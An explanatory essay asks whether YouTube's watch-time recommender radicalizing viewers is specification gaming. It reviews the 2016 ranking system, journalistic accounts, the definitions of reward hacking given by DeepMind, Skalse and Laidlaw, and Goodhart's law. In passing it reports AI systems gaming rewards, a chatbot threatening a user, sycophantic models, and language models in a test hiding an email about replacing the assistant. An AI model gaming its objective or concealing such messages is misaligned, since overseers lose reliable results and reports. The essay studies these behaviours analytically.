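# Is YouTube radicalization a genuine case of specification gaming?

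## The YouTube case and how its recommendations work

YouTube is Google's video-sharing site. Much of what people watch there comes from its recommender system, which chooses and orders the videos offered to each viewer. From 2012 YouTube ranked these videos largely by watch time, the minutes a viewer spends watching. From about 2018 critics said that ranking by watch time had led people who came for ordinary political videos towards conspiracy theories and the far right.

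Writers on AI safety cited the story as an example of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. On that reading, the recommender increased watch time as intended but also radicalized viewers, which nobody at YouTube had asked for. Many people dispute this reading, partly because the facts are hard to get. Someone can accept that the recommender steered viewers towards extreme videos and still deny that this was gaming, since more watching may be exactly what the company wanted. Others think viewers got what they chose, or doubt that recommendations influenced enough people for there to be an effect to explain.

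### Choosing a few videos out of millions

A platform may care about advertising revenue, returning users, and perhaps civic goals. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that these goals are of little use when software has to choose what to show one person right now, because nobody has a good way to measure how a single choice affects a long-term goal. Platforms do get feedback on every item shown in the form of clicks and viewing minutes, so they optimise these as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want.

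*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), a paper by three Google engineers, describes the recommendation system YouTube used at the time. The system ran two neural networks (programs that learn their behaviour from examples) in sequence. The first, the candidate generation network, narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred that might suit a given person. It used that person's past viewing and searches, plus coarse facts such as age and region, and relied on the tendency of people with similar histories to watch similar things.

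The engineers trained this network to predict a video in a person's history from what that person had done beforehand. A completed video counted as a success. YouTube also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, but too few people used them to cover the less popular parts of the library. The engineers wrote that they "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction". They called the prediction task a "surrogate problem" and gave an example of how it can go wrong. If a viewer has just searched for Taylor Swift, the best prediction of the next video is one from the search results page, so a network given that search will fill the home page with the same results. This scores well on the surrogate but makes a very poor home page. The engineers fixed the problem by discarding the order of events, so that the network had no information about which search came last.

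### Ranking by expected watch time

The ranking network then scores the few hundred candidates. Because there are so few, it can use hundreds of facts about each one, such as how many videos from the same channel the viewer has watched, or whether the viewer was recently shown the video but didn't watch it. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the highest-scoring ones.

The score was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression (one showing of one video to one viewer), though the engineers kept adjusting it in response to live tests. They preferred watch time to the chance of a click because ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that people open and then abandon.

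To get expected minutes out of the network, they adapted logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event. The event here is a click. Ordinarily every past showing would count once. Covington, Adams and Sargin counted each unclicked showing as one, and each clicked showing as the amount of time the viewer went on to watch. Suppose there are $N$ showings, $k$ of them end in a click, and $T_i$ is the watch time that follows click $i$. The odds that the model learns are the total weight of the clicked showings divided by the total weight of the unclicked ones:

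$$\text{odds}=\frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}=\frac{E[T]}{1-P}\approx E[T]\,(1+P)$$

$E[T]$ is the average watch time per showing, with an unclicked showing counting as zero, and $P=k/N$ is the click rate. The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by $N$. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) reviews the method, tests an alternative on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and puts YouTube's click rate at around 0.01. At that rate the extra factor changes the result by about one percent, so the odds are approximately the expected watch time.

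A made-up example shows the effect. Video A has a lurid thumbnail but little substance, and video B is a long talk with a dull title.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 50 | 20 |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 1 | 8 |
| Total minutes | 50 | 160 |
| Minutes per showing | 0.050 | 0.160 |
| Learned odds | 50/950 ≈ 0.053 | 160/980 ≈ 0.163 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first. Ranking by expected watch time puts B first, because B's expected watch time is about three times A's, even though B drew fewer than half as many clicks. The approximation overstates A's expected watch time slightly more than B's, but at these click rates it could only reverse the order of two videos whose expected watch times were within about 3 percent of each other.

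The weighting improved the model's predictions. The engineers tested their models on pairs of showings from the same page, one clicked and one not, and counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted whenever the model scored the unclicked video higher. When they weighted all showings equally, that error rose by 4.1 percent. They made the final decision on any change using live experiments, which measured click rates, watch time and other signs of engagement. The measures used to judge the system therefore largely overlapped with its training target.

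The formula doesn't refer to a video's topic or to whether the viewer was glad to have watched it. A white nationalist video and a cake-decorating video score the same if the network predicts the same watch time for both. Length does affect the score, though. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* argues that systems trained on watch time tend to over-favour long videos, including ones that suit the viewer less well, and that this bias reinforces itself as the system learns from its own recommendations. The data come from Kuaishou, so the argument applies to YouTube only by analogy.

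All of this describes the system of about 2016. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues at Google, describes a ranker with several competing objectives. YouTube now tells users that it also draws on satisfaction surveys. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026) quotes Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at the company: "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable." The underlying technology has also changed, and *PLUM* (2025) reports tests on YouTube of a candidate generator built from a language model. A study of YouTube in 2022 therefore examines a different recommender from the one first accused of radicalizing viewers.

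### How the accusation arose

The charge that YouTube radicalizes viewers reached a wide public in March 2018 with *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, an opinion article in The New York Times by Zeynep Tufekci, who taught at the University of North Carolina. While she was watching Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign to check some quotations, YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and before long YouTube was recommending left-leaning conspiracy videos about secret government agencies and the attacks of September 11. When she tried subjects outside politics, videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

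Her explanation was that Google sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people stay, and the recommender had apparently detected that people stay for material more extreme than what they started with. She wrote that good data to test this suspicion was hard to come by. As support, she cited Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on the recommender before Google fired him in 2013, and a Wall Street Journal investigation that he had assisted. The investigation found that YouTube often fed far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news.

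Tufekci's own test is anecdotal. She used a couple of accounts, judged for herself which recommendations were more extreme, and gave no tally of what YouTube offered. Morris (2018) called the test unscientific in Fortune, although the article's headline, *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, treated its conclusion as settled. Some of the supporting evidence concerns partisan lean rather than extremity. Using his own program, Chaslot found that viewers who started from either candidate's videos were more likely to end up with a pro-Trump recommendation.

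The jogging example may also have a more ordinary explanation. Covington, Adams and Sargin observed that people often start with the most popular artists in a genre and then move to smaller niches, and that their system did better when it predicted the next video in the order people watched. A network that has learned this pattern could well recommend ultramarathon videos to joggers without favouring extreme content. Whether political videos work the same way is an empirical question that her test could not settle.

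A year later, Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), published in The New York Times, illustrated the theory with the story of Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout in West Virginia. Cain was broke and depressed when, in late 2014, YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host who also promoted anti-feminism. Over the next two years Cain moved on to other right-wing creators. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than double the year before, and far-right channels made up most of his media diet. He came to believe that Muslim immigrants threatened Western civilization and that innate differences in IQ explained racial disparities. In 2018 left-wing creators who copied the style of the right began to appear in his recommendations, and he changed sides. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists his story under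 "YouTube Recommendations Implicated in Political Radicalization of User".

This is better evidence than Tufekci's in one respect, because Cain handed over his YouTube history, a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. It is still a single case, and an unusual one, since Roose found Cain through a video in which Cain denounced the far right. The log starts in 2015, after the recommendation that opens the story. It shows what Cain watched and searched for, but not how many of the videos YouTube recommended and how many he sought out himself. Molyneux also moved further right in those years, so a loyal viewer would have seen more extreme material even if the recommender had done nothing.

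Roose wrote that many of the forces behind the radicalization of young men have nothing to do with social media, and that YouTube "may have played a role". YouTube officials denied that the system steered people to extremes. They said internal tests had found that people who watched an extreme video got more moderate recommendations on average, but they declined to share the data.

### Four things that "radicalization" can mean

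Tufekci and Roose described different things. Tufekci reported what YouTube recommended to her, but she did not come to believe in Holocaust denial. Cain, whom Roose described, watched extreme videos and came to believe a good part of what he heard, though he says he never accepted Holocaust denial or the case for a white ethnostate. Acting on such beliefs, by violence or by joining a movement, is a further step. People use "radicalization" to mean being recommended extreme content, watching it, believing it or acting on it. Strictly, the word means a lasting move towards extreme beliefs or acts, so being recommended extreme content or watching it is only exposure.

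With a click rate near one in a hundred, the great majority of recommendations never lead to viewing. The link from viewing to belief is also loose. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far each would support groups that broke the law or used violence for the respondent's own side on issues such as abortion or immigration. They then compared the viewing of 52 people whose answers had become markedly more extreme with that of 286 whose answers had not. The first group's videos contained 13 percent more language of grievance and 6.8 percent more anger. These gaps are modest, and the anger and grievance in that group's viewing fell during the year their views hardened. The survey also measured only stated willingness to support groups that break the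 law, not action.

### Whose aims count

Tufekci compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves increasingly fatty and sugary food. The customers' tastes adjust and they ask for more. When the health department complains, the managers reply that they are only serving what people want. The restaurant stands for the company, the customers for viewers, and the health department for society, and their aims can differ. YouTube earns money from attention. A viewer may want one thing while watching and another in hindsight. Cain felt he was "chasing uncomfortable truths" while he watched, and later said he had been brainwashed. Society includes everyone who has to live with the results, even people who never use YouTube.

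The rival positions differ over which of these aims the recommender failed, if it failed any:

- Watch time was a proxy for satisfied viewers, and the recommender raised it in ways that YouTube's own designers did not want.
- The recommender matched people with videos they chose to watch, so extreme viewing reflects a demand that was already there.
- YouTube wanted viewing time because it sells advertising, and it got what it wanted at other people's expense.
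- Recommendations moved too few people towards extremism for the case to count as one at all.

In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan objects to blaming rabbit holes on the algorithm or its users alone. He thinks they emerge from the interaction between the two. He adds that researchers are not close to being able to observe these feedback loops in full, partly because the platforms give them too little access.

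## What counts as specification gaming

Whether the YouTube case is specification gaming depends partly on whose aims count. The definition given earlier, meeting the literal objective but missing the intended outcome, comes from *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind. DeepMind is an AI laboratory with the same parent company as YouTube. Most of the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns to collect more of a numerical reward.

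In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Turning the block upside down also raises its bottom face and is much easier than stacking it, so the agent learned to do that instead. It is obvious what the researchers wanted and that they did not get it, whereas it is not obvious what YouTube wanted or whether it got it.

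Krakovna and colleagues concede that even in the laboratory there is no objective way to tell a hack from a clever solution. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, once played a move that astonished human experts and was pivotal in the match. That move and the flipped block were both unexpected ways to score. People admire the move and call the flip gaming because they wanted only the first result. A recommender that leads a jogger to ultramarathons and a Trump supporter to Holocaust denial may likewise have made both recommendations because each viewer would watch something more intense.

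### The list of known examples

Victoria Krakovna also keeps a public list of examples, with a narrower test. Its introduction calls specification gaming a somewhat vague category and says that she particularly means "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". One clear hack on the list is an agent that was supposed to win a boat race. Its designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the track, so it went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished. A recommender that offers people slightly too many long videos is just a suboptimal solution.

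Neither of two copies of the list includes a recommender system. One, on GitHub, is titled *Goal Misgeneralisation* and has about 70 entries running up to 2023. The other, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is earlier and has about 60. Nearly all the entries are game-playing agents, simulated robots or designs produced by simulated evolution. The closest to YouTube are language models: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened a user; Meta's Galactica, which made up scientific papers; and models that tend to agree with the user's opinions.

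YouTube's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't belong there. The list grows through submissions, so perhaps nobody has submitted YouTube. Some of the entries aren't clear hacks either. The entry for Bing's threats gives the misspecified goal as predicting the most likely next word, which describes how people train language models in general and isn't much of a loophole. A better reason for doubt is that a YouTube entry would be hard to complete. Each entry in the later copy lists an intended goal, the behaviour and a misspecified goal. For YouTube the misspecified goal would be expected watch time, but the behaviour is in dispute, and nobody could fill in the intended goal without first deciding whose aims count.

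### Broader and narrower definitions

Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) points out that some keep that term for exploits a system learns during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a flawed measure. This report uses the two terms interchangeably. Definitions of specification gaming differ in ways that could change the verdict on YouTube.

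Definitions of specification gaming differ over whose intention counts. Krakovna and colleagues refer to the designer's intent, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise treats the true objective as what developers want. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores highly and is unintended by "a model's developers or users". If users' intentions count, a recommender could game its objective even when the company is pleased with the result, provided that viewers wanted something else.

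The definitions also differ over whether the failure must be unexpected. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes specification gaming as the result of a flaw that the designers did not foresee. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines reward hacking as pursuing a high-scoring strategy that is "unexpected and undesirable". The DeepMind definition does not require surprise, so a case could still qualify if the company knew what its objective would do and used it anyway, as long as it wanted a different outcome.

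In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). They apply "specification gaming" to techniques "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted", such as the boat going in circles. They later give YouTube and Facebook as examples of a slower and subtler misspecification. The companies asked for engagement, extremist content turned out to engage some users, and the systems learned to serve it. Rudner and Toner therefore consider YouTube's objective flawed, but do not quite say that the recommender gamed it.

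Their account also depends on a guess that the ideal specification "would presumably be to maximize user engagement without radicalizing subsets of users". If YouTube's managers did want that, there was a gap between the ideal and the design, but there was none if they wanted engagement and had no view about radicalization.

### Two formal definitions

Two groups of researchers have expressed the idea mathematically by comparing policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a recommender's rule for deciding which videos to show to whom. The expected proxy return of a policy $\pi$, written $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$, is the total amount of the optimised quantity that the policy produces on average. Its expected true return, written $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$, is the total amount of what people want that it produces on average.

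Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

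Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the owner rewards the robot for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no change that earns more reward leaves fewer rooms clean. If the owner rewards it for cleaning only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic earns more reward but cleans fewer rooms.

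This standard is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives rates every policy the same. Almost any measure a company could use is therefore hackable. They add that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Hackability means that some change of policy would improve the proxy while worsening the true objective, but a given system may never find that change. Showing that watch time is hackable therefore establishes very little about what happened at YouTube.

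Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think the standard too strict to be useful. They start from why designers choose a proxy in the first place, which is that it goes along with what they want in the behaviour they have seen or can imagine. They call the policy behind that behaviour the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward for a single action and $R$ the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ that someone has optimised for $\tilde R$ satisfies both of these:

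$$\operatorname{corr}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\tilde R, R) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

A system hacks a proxy when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, yet optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies. If someone trained a system on the exact opposite of what they wanted, the results would be terrible, but nobody would say that the system had hacked a reasonable measure.

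Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under the base policy, which is ordinary human driving. When the cars were trained on average speed alone, they blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left everyone on the ramps stuck. The penalty for commuting time was about 25 times as large as under the base policy. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations of a pandemic and of insulin dosing, in a language model, and in a toy world with a tomato-watering robot. They mention recommender systems as a field where hand-designed rewards have led to bad results for users, but they did not test one.

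*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. If an optimised policy scores higher than the base policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward, the proxy is also hackable in Skalse's sense. The converse doesn't hold, because a policy can be worse than the best one available and still better than the base policy.

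### Goodhart's law

Both definitions are attempts to make Goodhart's law precise. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Classifying Specification Problems as Variants of Goodhart's Law* treats badly specified objectives in general as cases of the law. Laidlaw's definition stays close to Goodhart's wording. The regularity is the correlation between the proxy and the true objective under the base policy, and the pressure is optimisation. Skalse's definition covers any two policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders, and it doesn't require that the regularity ever existed.

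Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which relying too heavily on a metric can fail. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four main ones. Watch time could in principle suffer from all of them:

- Regressional: the metric and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the top scorers include some flukes. Some videos have long watch times because people fell asleep.
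- Extremal: the relationship changes at extreme values. An extra ten minutes may mean that a viewer is enjoying the site, while an extra five hours may mean that something is wrong.
- Causal: pushing up the metric does not push up the goal. Satisfied viewers stay longer, but playing the next video automatically may keep people there without satisfying them.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the metric. Video makers who learn that long viewing brings recommendations may pad their videos.

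*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Extremal Goodhart therefore most naturally fits definitions that require surprise. Adversarial Goodhart fits specification gaming least well, because people, not the system, are doing the gaming.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that which form applies depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same shift from useless to harmful as large discrepancies become more common. For YouTube, the weak form would mean that the engineers increased viewing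 without benefiting viewers. Only the strong form leaves viewers worse off, and both formal definitions require a loss.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a simple recommender. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety, and community wellbeing, but put only revenue and quality into the proxy because the others are hard to measure. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 units of each. A recommender that maximises the proxy produces about 7.1 units each of revenue and quality and none of the rest, a total of 14.1. As optimisation proceeds, the total rises and then falls, because further gains in revenue and quality reduce variety and wellbeing.

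The model shows how a recommender could fail to do what its designers want without exploiting an unusual loophole. It also assumes that the designers care about the community's wellbeing, and the argument over YouTube is partly about whether its designers did.

### An invented example

Suppose a video site can rank its recommendations in three ways, with the following made-up results per viewer per week. Endorsed minutes are those that viewers would, on reflection, be glad to have spent. Revenue is in cents.

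| Ranking policy | Minutes watched | Minutes endorsed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Watch time | 130 | 80 | 13 |
| Watch time, pushed hard | 150 | 55 | 15 |

The proxy is minutes watched. Suppose first that the true goal is endorsed minutes. Moving from clicks to watch time is a plain success, since viewers watch 30 more minutes and endorse 20 more. Pushing hard adds another 20 minutes of viewing and removes 25 endorsed ones. The proxy rises while the true return falls, so watch time is hackable in Skalse's sense. It is also a case of reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense if the click ranking is the base policy, because 55 is less than 60. (This assumes that under the click ranking the videos people watched for longer were usually also the ones they endorsed. The totals in the table can't show that.)

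Now suppose that the true goal is revenue. Revenue is always a tenth of minutes watched, so the two rank every policy identically and no hacking is possible. The final step earns the company two more cents, which is what it wanted. The recommender, the videos and the viewers are the same as before, and the viewers still lose their 25 endorsed minutes. The final step is no longer gaming only because someone else's goal now counts as the true one.

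If the goal is again endorsed minutes, but the 55 becomes 65, the two definitions give different results. Optimizing watch time hard still lowers endorsed minutes from 80 to 65, so the proxy is hackable under Skalse's definition. But 65 is more than the 60 minutes that viewers endorsed under the click ranking, so no reward hacking has occurred under Laidlaw's definition.

A critic could reply that the ordinary watch-time ranking is the right base policy, in which case the score fell from 80 to 65 and the site counts as specification gaming again. Laidlaw and colleagues tie the base policy to the behaviour designers have in mind when they choose the proxy. If this site was ranking by clicks when it adopted watch time, that favours the click ranking as the base policy. For the real YouTube, people could also argue for a list of the newest videos, or for no recommendations at all, and the claim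 that the recommender made things worse means something different depending on which base policy it is compared with.

The verdict also depends on how to count the minutes that viewers don't endorse. Under the revised numbers, ranking by clicks produces 40 of these minutes and optimizing hard for watch time produces 85. If each counts as a loss of half a minute, the base policy of ranking by clicks is worth a net 40 minutes and the final watch-time policy only 22.5, so the final policy is worse after all. Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the recommender hacked its objective, if one thinks wasted time is neutral and the other thinks it does harm.

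The example also shows why being hackable means so little. Suppose the site uses its watch-time ranking in 76 percent of sessions and recommends nothing in the others, and that people who get no recommendations watch nothing. Viewers then watch an average of 98.8 minutes and endorse 60.8 of them. Switching from this peculiar mixture to the click ranking raises viewing to 100 minutes and lowers endorsed minutes to 60. So watch time was hackable even before anyone pushed it hard, but the switch loses less than one endorsed minute, which no critic of YouTube would care about.

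### What a genuine case needs

A genuine case of specification gaming needs an intended outcome that can diverge from the metric. If the people whose intention counts wanted watch time for its own sake, or wanted something that always rises with it, then the recommender wasn't gaming its specification by maximizing watch time. YouTube has said publicly that it wanted satisfied viewers, while its critics point to its advertising income. The company may also have wanted both without deciding how much of one it would trade for the other. The formal definitions can't be applied to that case until someone specifies the trade-off.

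The bad result must also score well on the metric. If extreme videos held people no longer than other videos did, recommending them was a mistake that a better-optimised system would have made less often. With specification gaming, the problem gets worse as the system gets better at maximising its metric. Tufekci's explanation fits this pattern, since she thought the recommender had detected that people stay for more extreme material.

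The optimisation also has to cause the result. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues checked for this in one test, where language models sorted a user's email. One message suggested that the user replace the email assistant, the model's own role. A model might hide such a message for innocent reasons, so they also measured how often it hid a similar message about replacing a different assistant, and counted only the excess as gaming. The equivalent for YouTube is to ask how much extreme viewing there would have been under a different objective. Showing that recommendations led people to extreme videos isn't quite enough, because a system that ranked by clicks might have recommended the same videos.

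Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" broadly, for any search that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy score. The term can therefore apply to YouTube's recommender of 2016, even though it learned to predict viewing from past records and was not a reinforcement-learning agent. YouTube's engineers also ran such a search when they used live experiments to pick changes that raised engagement. If the site drifted towards extreme videos in that way, the engineers were part of the optimiser.

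The narrow reading requires the result to exploit a loophole that the designers did not foresee. Google's engineers knew by 2016 that their measure was imperfect, but they may well not have foreseen that it could fail by promoting political extremism. After Tufekci's article in 2018, they could hardly have missed the possibility. So on this reading, the same recommendation might count as specification gaming in 2015 and as an accepted side effect in 2019.

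Even an unforeseen result might not be a clear hack by the standard of Krakovna's list. In two of the list's examples, the boat never finished its race and the red block never ended up on the blue one. By contrast, a recommender that shows a white nationalist video to someone who watches all of it has roughly done its job of finding a video that person will watch. To call that a hack, one must argue that the designers wanted more than watching and that the video didn't provide the rest. YouTube radicalization is therefore much easier to defend as specification gaming under the broad DeepMind definition than under the narrow one.

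### Failures that look similar

A propagandist who works out what YouTube tends to recommend and makes videos to suit is misusing the system, because they are deliberately turning it to their own ends. Specification gaming can happen at the same time, since the recommender's objective may explain why it promoted the videos. But if the videos spread only because supporters shared the links, there was no specification gaming.

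Harm to third parties is a separate case. A recommender might earn the company revenue and show viewers videos they endorse on reflection, while other people suffer from what those viewers go on to believe or do. A committed extremist, for example, may be glad to have found the videos. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designers are malicious or indifferent. Such harm may be a stronger reason for regulation than a technical mistake, but it is specification gaming only if someone whose intention counts meant to avoid it.

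A system can also score well by changing what people want. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic app that could earn a high reward either by satisfying its users with good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. They call the nudging reward tampering because it alters the users' preferences, which help determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. A recommender would be tampering if it changed its viewers' preferences so that they were easier to keep watching, but not if it only showed them videos they already liked.

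In goal misgeneralization, the objective is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose capabilities carry over to new situations but whose goal does not. Suppose YouTube had trained its network on the correct objective, endorsed minutes, when most long talks on the site were good lectures. The network might have learned to recommend long talks. If conspiracy theorists then began to upload long talks, the network would recommend those too, even though viewers didn't endorse them and the objective gave no credit for them. More varied training data would address this problem, whereas specification gaming calls for a different objective.

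Researchers don't always draw the line between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in the same place. In one case that Rogero calls reward hacking, networks trained to spot pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise hospitals where pneumonia was common, then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. If the diagnoses in the training data were right, this looks more like goal misgeneralization. The usual accusation against YouTube is easier to classify, because critics say that extreme videos really did keep people watching. If they did, the network had learned its objective correctly, which would rule out goal misgeneralization.

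## The case that watch time was a proxy that failed

If YouTube's recommender learned its objective correctly and still radicalized people, the objective was at fault. On this view, the company wanted satisfied viewers and used watch time as a proxy for satisfaction, but the recommender raised watch time in ways that didn't satisfy viewers, such as promoting extreme political videos.

### Chaslot, Vendrov and Nixon

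Guillaume Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer whom Tufekci cited, said in TNW's *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) that a well-tuned recommender could help people get what they want, but that YouTube's was "built to get you addicted to YouTube". It counted a recommendation as a success if it led to watch time, which may suit a company that sells advertising but may not match what the viewer wants. Chaslot thinks this might have worked while people came for cat videos, gaming and music. He worries more about news, because he believes videos become more engaging the closer they get to breaking YouTube's rules.

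The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of one of Chaslot's talks describes a feedback loop. Video makers saw that divisive videos did well and made more of them, which gave the recommender more to promote. Flat-earthers and opponents of vaccination did well partly because they are active communities that put a lot of work into their videos. He said that when he raised the problem at YouTube, his colleagues had little incentive to act because they feared losing watch time. The summary compares the recommender to a self-driving car that shows advertisements to its passenger and so favours long routes and traffic jams.

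Chaslot's inside knowledge is old, since he left Google about a year after YouTube adopted watch time. His later evidence comes from his own project, AlgoTransparency, which tracks the videos that YouTube recommends from the largest number of channels. In 2019 it flagged a video by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about the Mueller report on Donald Trump's campaign and Russia. YouTube recommended the video very widely for two days, although relatively few people had watched it. Google said it could not reproduce the project's results, and Chaslot said that nobody really understood the episode, so it is poor evidence that the pursuit of watch time caused the recommendations.

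He also said that YouTube designed its recommendations to waste people's time. If that is literally true, the recommender failed its viewers but did what its designers intended. Whether this was specification gaming then depends on whether viewers' intentions count.

In a 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that YouTube, Facebook, Netflix and Twitter optimise for things that are easy to measure and improve, such as clicks and time spent, which are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They think the companies use these measures because better targets are hard to build, not because they prefer them. Each company would also rather leave the risky early research to someone else. Vendrov and Nixon expect the companies to invest heavily in better recommenders once someone shows that these are practical and profitable.

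The essay listed political radicalization among the side effects of the current metrics. A note added in October 2021 acknowledged that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", and said that the main argument did not strongly depend on it. The essay estimated that people spend 100 million person-years on the big recommenders every year, and assumed that better recommendations would improve that time by 1 percent, a gain equal to a million years of healthy life annually. That figure would be the same if no viewer ever became an extremist. A proxy can fail by making viewers' time slightly worse, and showing that it also radicalized a few people requires separate evidence.

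### From clicks to watch time

The best evidence that watch time was a proxy comes from YouTube itself. Before 2012 the site's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, and uploaders took advantage. Some, nicknamed "Reply Girls", copied the tags of a popular video and used cleavage in the thumbnail to draw viewers. Cristos Goodrow, then an engineering director at YouTube, gave WNYC Studios the example of a video whose thumbnail showed a boxer being knocked out but which was just somebody talking about the fight.

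In *YouTube Now*, a 2012 post, Meyerson explained the remedy to video makers on the company's behalf. YouTube would now suggest videos that increased a viewer's time on the site, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". If people watched more, Meyerson wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". That sentence is central to the proxy case because it treats watch time as a sign of something else the company wanted. But he also gave more revenue for YouTube's partners as a reason, and he opened the post by comparing YouTube with television and saying the site had a lot of growing to do.

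Goodrow wrote in 2021 that views fell 20 percent as soon as YouTube started using watch time in its recommendations. The company kept the change, so it can't have wanted views for their own sake. But watch time went up, so the decision doesn't show that YouTube wanted watch time only as a sign of viewers' happiness.

In the 2012 interview, Goodrow compared the change to buying a camera. A salesperson can tell you which model most people buy, but you would get better advice if customers came back and told the shop how much they liked theirs. The comparison makes watch time sound like a better measure of satisfaction than it is. Watch time is more like a record of how many hours each customer spent with the camera. A shop would learn more from that than from counting sales, but it still wouldn't know who was pleased, because some of those hours might have been spent trying to get the camera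 to work.

### From watch time to valued watchtime

YouTube later accepted much the same criticism. In an early 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Cristos Goodrow said that the time people spend on a video is related to the value they get from it, but perhaps not perfectly. He recalled flicking through television channels late one night and ending up watching *Under Siege 2*. If someone had asked him the next day, he said, he would have told them he wished he had gone to bed.

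YouTube therefore began asking viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so the company trained a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. It holds back some answers from training to check the predictions.

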